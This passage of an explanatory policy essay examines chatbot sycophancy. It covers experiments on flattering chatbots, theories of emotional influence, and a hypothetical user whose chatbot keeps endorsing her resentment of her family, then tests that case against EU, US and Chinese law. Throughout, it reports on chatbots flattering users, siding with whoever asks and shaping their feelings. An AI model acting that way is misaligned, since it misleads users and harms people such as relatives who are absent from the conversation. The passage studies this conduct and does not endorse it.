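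The plain AI label, which resembles the notices that California and New York require, had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The fuller warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and feel less inclined to use it again. They did not reliably make people less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. A small benefit is still possible given the estimates, but a company could not rely on such a warning to undo the effect of its chatbot's advice.

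People can evidently recognise flattery and still respond to it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering, and noticed the sycophancy increasing. In most kinds of conflict, they found the more flattering replies less warm. But when the conflict was personal and concerned a relationship, such as a quarrel with a sister, warmth ratings rose again at the most flattering level.

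### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues also ran a longer experiment with 1,364 American adults and randomly assigned them to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks.

| Measure | Flattering chatbot compared with the neutral one |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot for advice | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 |
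| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference |

The fall in satisfaction is the most worrying result, but it is less than a fifth of a point, and the researchers had planned that measure as exploratory. They linked the fall to a narrowing gap between how well people felt their friends understood them and how well they felt the chatbot did. The friends hadn't become less understanding, but people were now comparing them with a chatbot that agreed with everything.

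The chatbot ran on a 2024 model and kept no memory between conversations, so a current product with such memory might have a stronger effect. None of the main measures assessed people's views on how much anger is reasonable in a given situation. The claim that chatbots change people's standards for anger over months or years is therefore a conjecture. Ibrahim and colleagues also leave open whether the effects they found would grow or level off.

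### Affective self-alienation

Ifländer and colleagues call the lasting change they fear "affective self-alienation". A person's emotional responses gradually come to reflect a system's influence and lose touch with the person's own history of judging what matters. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. Repeated conversations with an AI system can change how people feel, as well as what they believe or choose.
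2. The new feelings come from the system and not from the person's own values.
3. The person can't easily notice the change, because emotions direct attention, and someone who has stopped caring about a thing also stops looking for it.
4. The change can be a harm even if the person is content with it.

The experiments partly support the first premise, since three weeks of flattery slightly changed how people felt about their social lives. There is no direct evidence for the deeper change that Ifländer and colleagues describe.

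The second premise is hard to apply to a particular person. A user's sense of how angry to be at a sister already came from parents, school and television, so calling it the user's own requires some test of ownership. One possible test is whether people would accept a change in that sense if they knew how it came about. A user who learned that the chatbot had also taken the sister's side might well discard its verdict. But the third premise weakens this test, because the system might also have produced the person's willingness to accept the change.

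The labelling experiment fits the third premise only loosely. It showed that flattery still influenced people who knew about it, which is different from people failing to notice that they had changed. Other people could also notice the change. If the user began to treat every small slight as a betrayal, the sister would probably be the first to point it out.

Ifländer and colleagues support the fourth premise with a comparison to adaptive preferences, a philosophical term for learning to want only what one's circumstances allow. A girl whose family forbids her to study may stop wanting to, but her contentment doesn't show that she lost nothing. The comparison is persuasive when a chatbot narrows what someone can feel or question, but less so when a user gradually loses a crippling sense of guilt. Whether such a change harms someone depends on how it affects their life and their ability to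 judge for themselves, so a regulator would still need evidence about both.

### Affective sovereignty

Affective sovereignty, the principle that people should have the final say over what their own emotions mean, seems like a natural remedy. According to Inoshita, Kim (2026) defended it on the ethical grounds of autonomy and dignity, and held that it should apply however good the machine's predictions became. Inoshita instead tries to derive the principle from the limits of measurement.

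The derivation starts by defining an emotion's meaning as the distribution of labels that people would give it. This definition is awkward because the user knows no better than anyone else how strangers would label a message about a piano. If meaning were only this distribution, an opinion poll would have more authority than the user on what the emotion means.

Inoshita next argues that the few annotators who label each message can't capture the full range of emotions readers would see in it. If one reader in ten would see grief in the user's message, a panel of five would miss it 59% of the time. This is a serious problem for current systems, but a panel of fifty would miss it only about 0.5% of the time. Paying for more annotators can therefore reduce the problem, although readers would still disagree about what the message expressed.

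A further premise is that nobody should treat a system as the authority on something it can't recover. This is sensible, but it only rules out the system. To give authority to the user, Inoshita argues that the person who has an emotion knows the most about its context. That is usually true, though an old friend might see that someone's anger is mostly grief for their mother. Inoshita claims only that the person feeling the emotion should have the last word, not that they are always right.

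So the principle of affective sovereignty survives, mainly because of the last premise, and it would let the user reject a chatbot's statement that they are "really just sad". It doesn't answer the user's question, because whether an emotion is justified is separate from what it means, and the sister has a stake in whether it is justified. The principle also gives little protection against flattery, because a chatbot that agrees with everything never disputes the user's account of their own feelings but can still influence it.

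### Friends, novels and therapists

Friends, novels and therapists also change what people think they should feel, and few people want a regulator to check novels for this influence. The experiments give some support to this objection to treating chatbots differently. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found no detectable difference in a flattering reply's influence when people attributed it to a person rather than an AI. A friend who always takes the user's side may do as much damage per conversation as a chatbot that does the same. The case for treating chatbots differently therefore has to rest on how many people they advise, how similar their advice is, and who controls it.

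Newspaper advice columnists reached millions of readers before chatbots did, but most of those readers saw an answer to somebody else's letter. A chatbot answers each user's own question at any hour. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects could add up across hundreds of millions of users. They could if they last, but a tiny fall in satisfaction that disappears when someone stops using the chatbot would matter much less than a lasting one, however many people it affected.

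A user who asks three friends about the piano will probably hear three opinions, perhaps including one from somebody who likes the sister. Three chatbots trained on similar text and ratings may give much the same answer. Critics often fear that this uniformity will impose one culture's feelings on everybody, and for some norms it might. Another danger is that chatbots will agree with whoever is asking, as the models in the ELEPHANT results often did. The sisters could then each be told that she is right and end up further apart.

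The strongest reason to treat chatbots differently from friends, therapists and novels is that companies control them for profit. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, so a company can gain from flattery. A friend who encourages a family quarrel may have to face the relatives involved. Therapists also earn money from clients who return, but they answer to a licensing board. Publishers profit from novels that please readers, but they can't rewrite every copy overnight or fit each one to its reader's grievances.

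A company can do both, and it could use the same control to make its chatbot less flattering, as the FIGS results show, but users' preferences give it little reason to. Leaving the chatbot flattering also harms the sister, who may never have used it and doesn't get to rate it.

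## One conversation under each set of rules

Nora is 34 and uses a general-purpose chatbot, typing to it mostly to plan meals and draft work emails. One evening in March she mentions that her mother mocked her new job in front of the whole family. The chatbot replies that resentment is a healthy response to that kind of treatment. She returns to the subject two or three evenings a week, writing that her brother forgot to ask about her medical test or that her mother expects her to host another holiday. Each time, the chatbot tells her that her resentment is healthy. In April she skips her brother's birthday dinner. By June she has stopped answering her family's calls.

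Nora never mentions suicide, and she sleeps and works as usual. The chatbot never suggests that she is ill. The company keeps her chats but attaches no emotion label to them, and it sells the chatbot as a helpful assistant without promising emotional support.

The distance from her family could do Nora good if they are cruel, but they may only be tactless, in which case she has lost people who love her over a few bad evenings. The chats contain only Nora's side, so neither the chatbot nor a regulator who read them could determine which is true.

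The table assumes that the same conversation takes place wherever each law applies.

| Rules | What triggers them | Who must act | What proof a case needs | Result for Nora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, emotion recognition | Inferring emotions from biometric data | Provider and deployer | That the system uses her voice, face or similar data | Don't apply, because she types |
| EU AI Act, manipulation | A manipulative or deceptive technique | Provider and deployer | A distorted decision and significant harm, actual or likely | Probably no breach |
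| Medical-device law | A medical purpose | Maker | Claims or design showing an intention to diagnose or treat | Not a device |
| Illinois therapy law | Offering therapy to the public | Company | That the service amounts to therapy | Probably doesn't apply |
| GDPR | Using personal data | Company | No legal basis, poor notice or another fault in handling data | Applies, but sets no standard for the advice |
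| Product liability and negligence | An injury | Maker, once somebody sues | A defect or carelessness that caused an injury courts recognise | Probably fails |
| US consumer protection law | A deceptive or unfair practice | Company | A misleading claim, or substantial injury | Probably fails, because the company promised little |
| China's companion rules | Sustained emotional interaction | Provider | Excessive flattery, dependence and damaged relationships, perhaps all three | The strongest case, if the rules cover the chatbot |
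| California's companion law | A chatbot able to meet social needs | Operator | A missing notice or suicide protocol | Probably covered, but no breach |
| New York's companion law | A design that simulates a continuing relationship | Operator | A missing notice or suicide protocol | Probably not covered |
| EU Digital Services Act | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and designation by the Commission | The designated company | A failure to assess or reduce risks across the service | Uncertain, even if the chatbot is ChatGPT |

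The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, has only just begun to apply to chatbots. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" because its search function has about 159 million monthly users in the EU. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including risks to mental wellbeing (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

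Nora's chats never search the web, so these duties may not cover them. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and left out its messaging service. Even if the duties cover chats, they concern risks across the whole service, so Nora would get no ruling on the advice she received.

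### Changing one fact at a time

If Nora spoke instead of typing, and the chatbot inferred distress from her voice, the EU's notice and high-risk duties for emotion recognition would apply, each from its own start date. These rules mainly govern how the software infers her feelings, so the chatbot could probably keep telling her that her resentment was healthy.

Suppose instead that she types, but her employer provides the chatbot and can read her chats. On the Commission's reading, the ban on inferring emotions at work still doesn't apply, because the system uses only her words. The GDPR matters much more here, because the employer would need its own legal basis for reading an employee's complaints about her mother, and her consent would count for little if she couldn't easily refuse. If the employer also used AI to evaluate her from the chats, the high-risk duties for employment would apply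 from December 2027. Voice input and a workplace setting could together trigger the ban, though neither does alone.

Advertising the same chatbot as a treatment for depression would change the company's position more than either, because medical-device law would then apply in both the US and the EU, as would the Illinois therapy law. A clinical trial might still miss the problem, since Nora could feel less depressed because she no longer sees her mother.

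If Nora were 15 and the company knew it, California's three-hour reminder would apply, but her evening chats would be too short to trigger it. In the EU her age would count as a vulnerability, but a regulator would still have to show distorted behaviour and significant harm. China would let her guardians, the people she is complaining about, see a summary of her use. US Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff are sponsoring the SAFE KIDS Act, which responds partly to fears of "unhealthy emotional dependence", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

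If she wrote that she no longer wanted to live, the crisis rules in any companion law that covered the chatbot would apply. If she then came to harm, a plaintiff could cite both an injury and a warning that the company had received. But once the chatbot had displayed a helpline number, neither American companion law would stop it from talking about her mother again in the same tone.

The company could also rename its assistant and sell it as "a friend who always has time for you". Even if Nora's conversation stayed the same word for word, New York would then be more likely to treat the assistant as an AI companion, and in China the company would find it harder to argue that the product only answers questions. Companies know how much these definitions matter. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that tech companies are trying to shape state rules so that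 they exempt some of their key products.

### Six gaps

The rules leave Nora's original case largely untouched for six reasons:

1. The EU's emotion rules depend on the type of input. They cover her voice but not her words, which reveal far more about her family. Horiuchi's test would remove that distinction, but it covers claims about what a person feels, and this chatbot mostly judges a feeling that Nora has already named.
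2. Medical and companion rules depend heavily on how a company describes or designs its product. The law firm Goodwin (2025) makes a related point about the EU AI Act, which places only minimal duties on most chatbots.
3. Lawsuits over defective products and the EU's ban on manipulation need an injury that someone can identify. A court is unlikely to count a daughter's unanswered phone calls as one.
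4. No rule in the table clearly requires a company to test how its chatbot's advice develops over months. Each reply to Nora would probably pass a safety check. Ifländer and colleagues cite a review of 144 open safety datasets, most of which look for content that is dangerous, toxic, biased or invasive of privacy.
5. Nora's family has almost no remedy. Her mother may be able to ask for the data that the company holds about her, since the chats describe her at length, but Nora's privacy would limit the answer. The GDPR gives the mother no say over the advice.
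6. No rule in the table specifically requires the company to disclose its emotional norms, such as when its chatbot will call resentment healthy. Nora can't compare chatbots on this point before she confides in one.

China's rules come closest to closing the second and third gaps, because they can cover an ordinary assistant and they count damaged relationships as a harm. As with the failing marriage, it would be hard to prove that the chatbot caused the break.

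### A duty of care and longer tests

A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress to impose one on chatbot developers and deployers and to require safety evaluations with published results. The proposal protects only minors, so it would not help Nora. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, proposes a duty for AI used in "emotionally sensitive contexts", which could include an adult's complaints about her family.

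In September 2026, US Senate negotiators drafted a broader version, a duty of care for AI firms (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws, so Americans could lose some existing protections before any court had decided what the new duty required.

Under a duty of care, Nora's chatbot might ask what her mother said afterwards, or point out that it has heard only one side. The duty would probably also make chatbots too cautious, since a company worried about lawsuits could send every user with a family quarrel to a therapist. It is also hard to define, because no profession has a standard for how much resentment toward a mother is justified, as doctors have for treating patients. A court would either wait for a clear injury, and so miss Nora's case, or make up the standard itself.

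Ifländer and colleagues propose tests that follow a conversation over many turns and can detect effects that build gradually. The FIGS experiments support the idea, since most of the flattery in them came after the first reply, but those conversations lasted only five messages.

A longer test could use software to play three users: a Nora with a cruel mother, a Nora with a tactless mother, and the tactless mother herself, asking about a daughter who won't answer the phone. Each user could have 40 ten-message conversations with the chatbot. The tester would check whether the chatbot's approval grew over time, whether it treated the cruel mother differently from the tactless one, and whether it sided with whoever was typing.

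Running each version 100 times would produce 120,000 replies. A large company could easily generate and score that many with software, but people would have to check the scores, and a small company might struggle to pay them.

This test would catch a chatbot that calls Nora's resentment healthy no matter what her mother did. The main objection is that the test measures replies but not their effects, because a simulated Nora has no real family relationships to damage. Ifländer and colleagues accept that researchers still lack good measures of dependence and lost autonomy. They add that self-reports are not enough, since people may not recognise how they have changed.

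Testers would also have to decide how much approval is too much. ELEPHANT reduces that problem by comparing a chatbot's responses to the two sides of the same quarrel. Testers don't need to know who is right to see that the chatbot has sided with both.

### Published policies, audits and data

A company could publish an emotional-response policy that explains how its chatbot handles anger, grief and family conflict, and when it will challenge a user. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish general guidance like this voluntarily. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) favours transparency and targeted safeguards over blanket bans. That paper concerns children, but requiring companies to publish an emotional-response policy would extend the same approach to adults.

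The policy would take little work to write. If the company promised in it that the chatbot would consider other people's side of a quarrel, and its tests showed that the chatbot rarely did, a state could sue for deception without proving that Nora was injured. But a company could write something too vague to break, like "we support your wellbeing". A law could require specific answers to questions such as whether the chatbot tells users that it has heard only one side. It could also require test results with the policy, since few people in Nora's position would read the policy itself.

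Independent audits could check whether a company's tests and policies match what its chatbot does. The DSA requires audits of the largest services and requires companies to share data with vetted researchers. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) lists users' mental and physical wellbeing among the risks these services must assess every year. If these duties extend to ChatGPT's chat function, an auditor could ask OpenAI how it looks for users who withdraw from their families, and what it does when it finds such a pattern.

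Researchers could look for that pattern themselves. Vetted researchers may request data to study risks across a service or to judge whether the company has reduced those risks. Other researchers have a right only to data that is public on the service, which would exclude Nora's private chats.

Giving researchers access to chats reduces users' privacy. Nora's chats describe her mother, her brother and a medical test, and removing the names would not stop a relative from recognizing them. Researchers could work inside the company's systems and take away only totals, but someone would still have to process what she confided. The results would also be limited, because people who already dislike their families may seek out a chatbot's sympathy. Audits have a different weakness, because without an agreed standard an auditor may only confirm that the company followed its own procedures.

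Another obstacle, according to the European Policy Centre, is that studying these harms in a clinic would turn a chatbot into a medical device. That seems too broad, because whether a product is a medical device depends on its maker's purpose, and studying a harm doesn't show an intention to treat anyone. But a company that feared the classification might refuse to take part, which would also leave regulators without evidence.

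### Letting users choose the style

Nora's chatbot could offer a setting that makes it challenge her more. The FIGS results suggest that written instructions can greatly reduce flattery, so a company could probably add one cheaply. She might use it if she wondered whether she was being unfair to her brother.

The EU is considering similar user controls. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. It would also add nearly twenty duties, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the proposal includes an off switch for addictive features. That switch would not necessarily change how a chatbot judges Nora's mother. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

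In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. The objection applies strongly to flattery, because someone who thinks the chatbot's answers are fair has no reason to look for a setting that makes them fairer.

Changing the default would help more. *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), by Domínguez de Olazábal's organisation, European Digital Rights (EDRi), called for the law to presume that addictive design is unfair if it removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling. Features that encourage people to spend more time or money would be off by default. A regulator could likewise require a balanced style unless the user chose another, but it would have to define "balanced".

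### The case against regulating the advice

A government that regulates what a chatbot says about resentment has to decide when resentment is healthy. Officials know nothing about Nora's mother, and many governments have an interest in keeping families together. A rule that favoured reconciliation might help a daughter whose mother is tactless and send another back to a mother who hits her. The second daughter may need to hear that her resentment is healthy, but a cautious company would stop its chatbot from telling her.

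This objection is strong under American law. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Colorado law that forbade licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law as it applied to her. It let her support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to move in the other direction. Eight of the nine justices held that the law discriminated by viewpoint and that the lower courts should have reviewed it far more strictly.

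Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment and affected speech only incidentally. The Court answered that calling speech therapy does not turn it into conduct. *SCOTUS to Colorado*, by the technology industry group NetChoice, applies that reasoning to expression online. A law that barred chatbots from calling resentment of one's family healthy, but let them recommend forgiveness, would face much the same problem. Calling the chatbot's reply a "design feature" might not protect the law from that challenge, even though the Garcia court distinguished an app's design from the ideas in it.

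*Chiles* still leaves states some room. The Court distinguished Colorado's law from rules that require businesses to disclose plain and uncontroversial facts, and from malpractice suits, which leave "breathing room" for speech because the patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. Legislators who require proof of injury make a rule safer under the First Amendment but less likely to cover Nora.

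Justice Elena Kagan wrote separately that the case would have been closer if the law had targeted a subject but stayed neutral between viewpoints, according to the Free Speech Center's *Chiles v. Salazar*. A rule requiring chatbots that advise on family disputes to say they have heard only one side might fit that description, since it would apply whether the chatbot recommended forgiveness or distance. A company could still object to having to make that statement, though it is true and hardly controversial.

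The reach of *Chiles* is uncertain. The majority described its ruling as narrow, but *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) reports that litigants had begun to use it in other cases by July. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* argues that the ruling weakens states' power to protect children from harmful therapy. It is also unclear whether the ruling applies to chatbots, because Chiles is a person with views of her own and courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

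AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* argues that the First Amendment protects what AI generates. It reasons that the Constitution protects communication whether or not a person composed the words, as it protected players' exchanges with computer-controlled characters in the Supreme Court's case on violent video games. The paper also relies on the rights of listeners. By that argument, Nora chose to ask about her mother and has an interest in hearing the answer without a state's edits. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* takes the opposite side and questions whether a chatbot is comparable to a library or bookshop.

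A California ruling from August 2026 gives regulators a possible reply. The judge refused to block a state law on addictive feeds and described personalised feeds for minors as a "mirror" of users' own interests, not protected speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The comparison with Nora's chatbot is too weak to support a rule about what it may tell her. The chatbot is something of a mirror when it repeats her grievances back to her, but it also composes a new opinion each evening, whereas a feed mostly arranges posts that other people wrote. Nora is also an adult.

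These free-speech arguments are strongest against rules about which feelings a chatbot may endorse. They are weaker against requirements for testing, audits and access to data, which leave the company free to decide what its chatbot says. A company might still claim that a testing rule pressures it to change lawful advice, particularly if the state publishes a ranking. But the company already decides how the chatbot talks to Nora about her mother, and she can't vote the company out, so the present position isn't neutral.

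There is also little evidence of lasting harm. The randomised experiments on flattering and relationship-seeking chatbots lasted no more than four weeks and found at most small effects on people's social lives. No known experiment shows that chatbots cause adults to cut off their families. Ambrose warns against moral panic and counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills, which could impose a costly patchwork of rules on companies while doing little to protect children.

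Critics can go further and object to the idea of a harm that users can't detect. If neither Nora's contentment nor a month-long trial counts as evidence against such a harm, a government could cite it to justify regulating almost any influence, including novels and sermons. Advocates of regulation therefore need to say what evidence would change their minds.

A company could test whether agreeable chatbots affect users' family relationships by randomly giving consenting adults either a more agreeable or a less agreeable chatbot for six months. It could then ask them, and with their permission a relative, how often they talk and how well they get on. If both groups stayed equally close to their families, the case for regulating the advice Nora received would be much weaker. If users of the more agreeable chatbot became less close to their families, researchers would still need to find out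 whether those families had treated them badly.
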